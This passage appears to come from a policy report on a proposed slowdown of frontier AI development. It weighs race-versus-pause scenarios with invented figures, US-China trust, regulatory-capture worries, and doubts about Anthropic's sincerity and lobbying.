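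The argument is strongest if people can control superintelligence and whoever builds it first can keep power. Suppose, with invented figures, that if America races a rival country, it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first and a 70 per cent chance of keeping control of what it builds. That gives a 56 per cent chance of a controlled American system. If America pauses alone, its chance of control might rise to 80 per cent while its chance of finishing first falls to 50 per cent, which gives 40 per cent. If both countries slow down equally, both chances are 80 per cent, which gives 64 per cent. On these figures, competition is a reason to reject a pause by one country and to seek a joint one.

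A joint slowdown needs trust, which is scarce. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does want tighter limits on chips for China alongside cooperation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that America could usefully begin alone, and that a domestic slowdown would also slow China because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and steal.

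Other critics worry that rules would protect companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argues that leading laboratories can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. This objection applies more to some measures than to others. A waiting period slows the leaders most, because it starts only when a company has built a much more capable model. Compulsory audits could be harder on a new competitor, which would have to pay for them before it had much revenue.

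Anthropic's own delay has drawn similar suspicion, partly because the company listed its shares 11 days before announcing its plan for legislation. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. Independent evaluators inside the company could answer the first complaint by publishing what they found, but Anthropic would still decide when it is ready.

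Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, suggests testing Anthropic's sincerity by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he notes that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.
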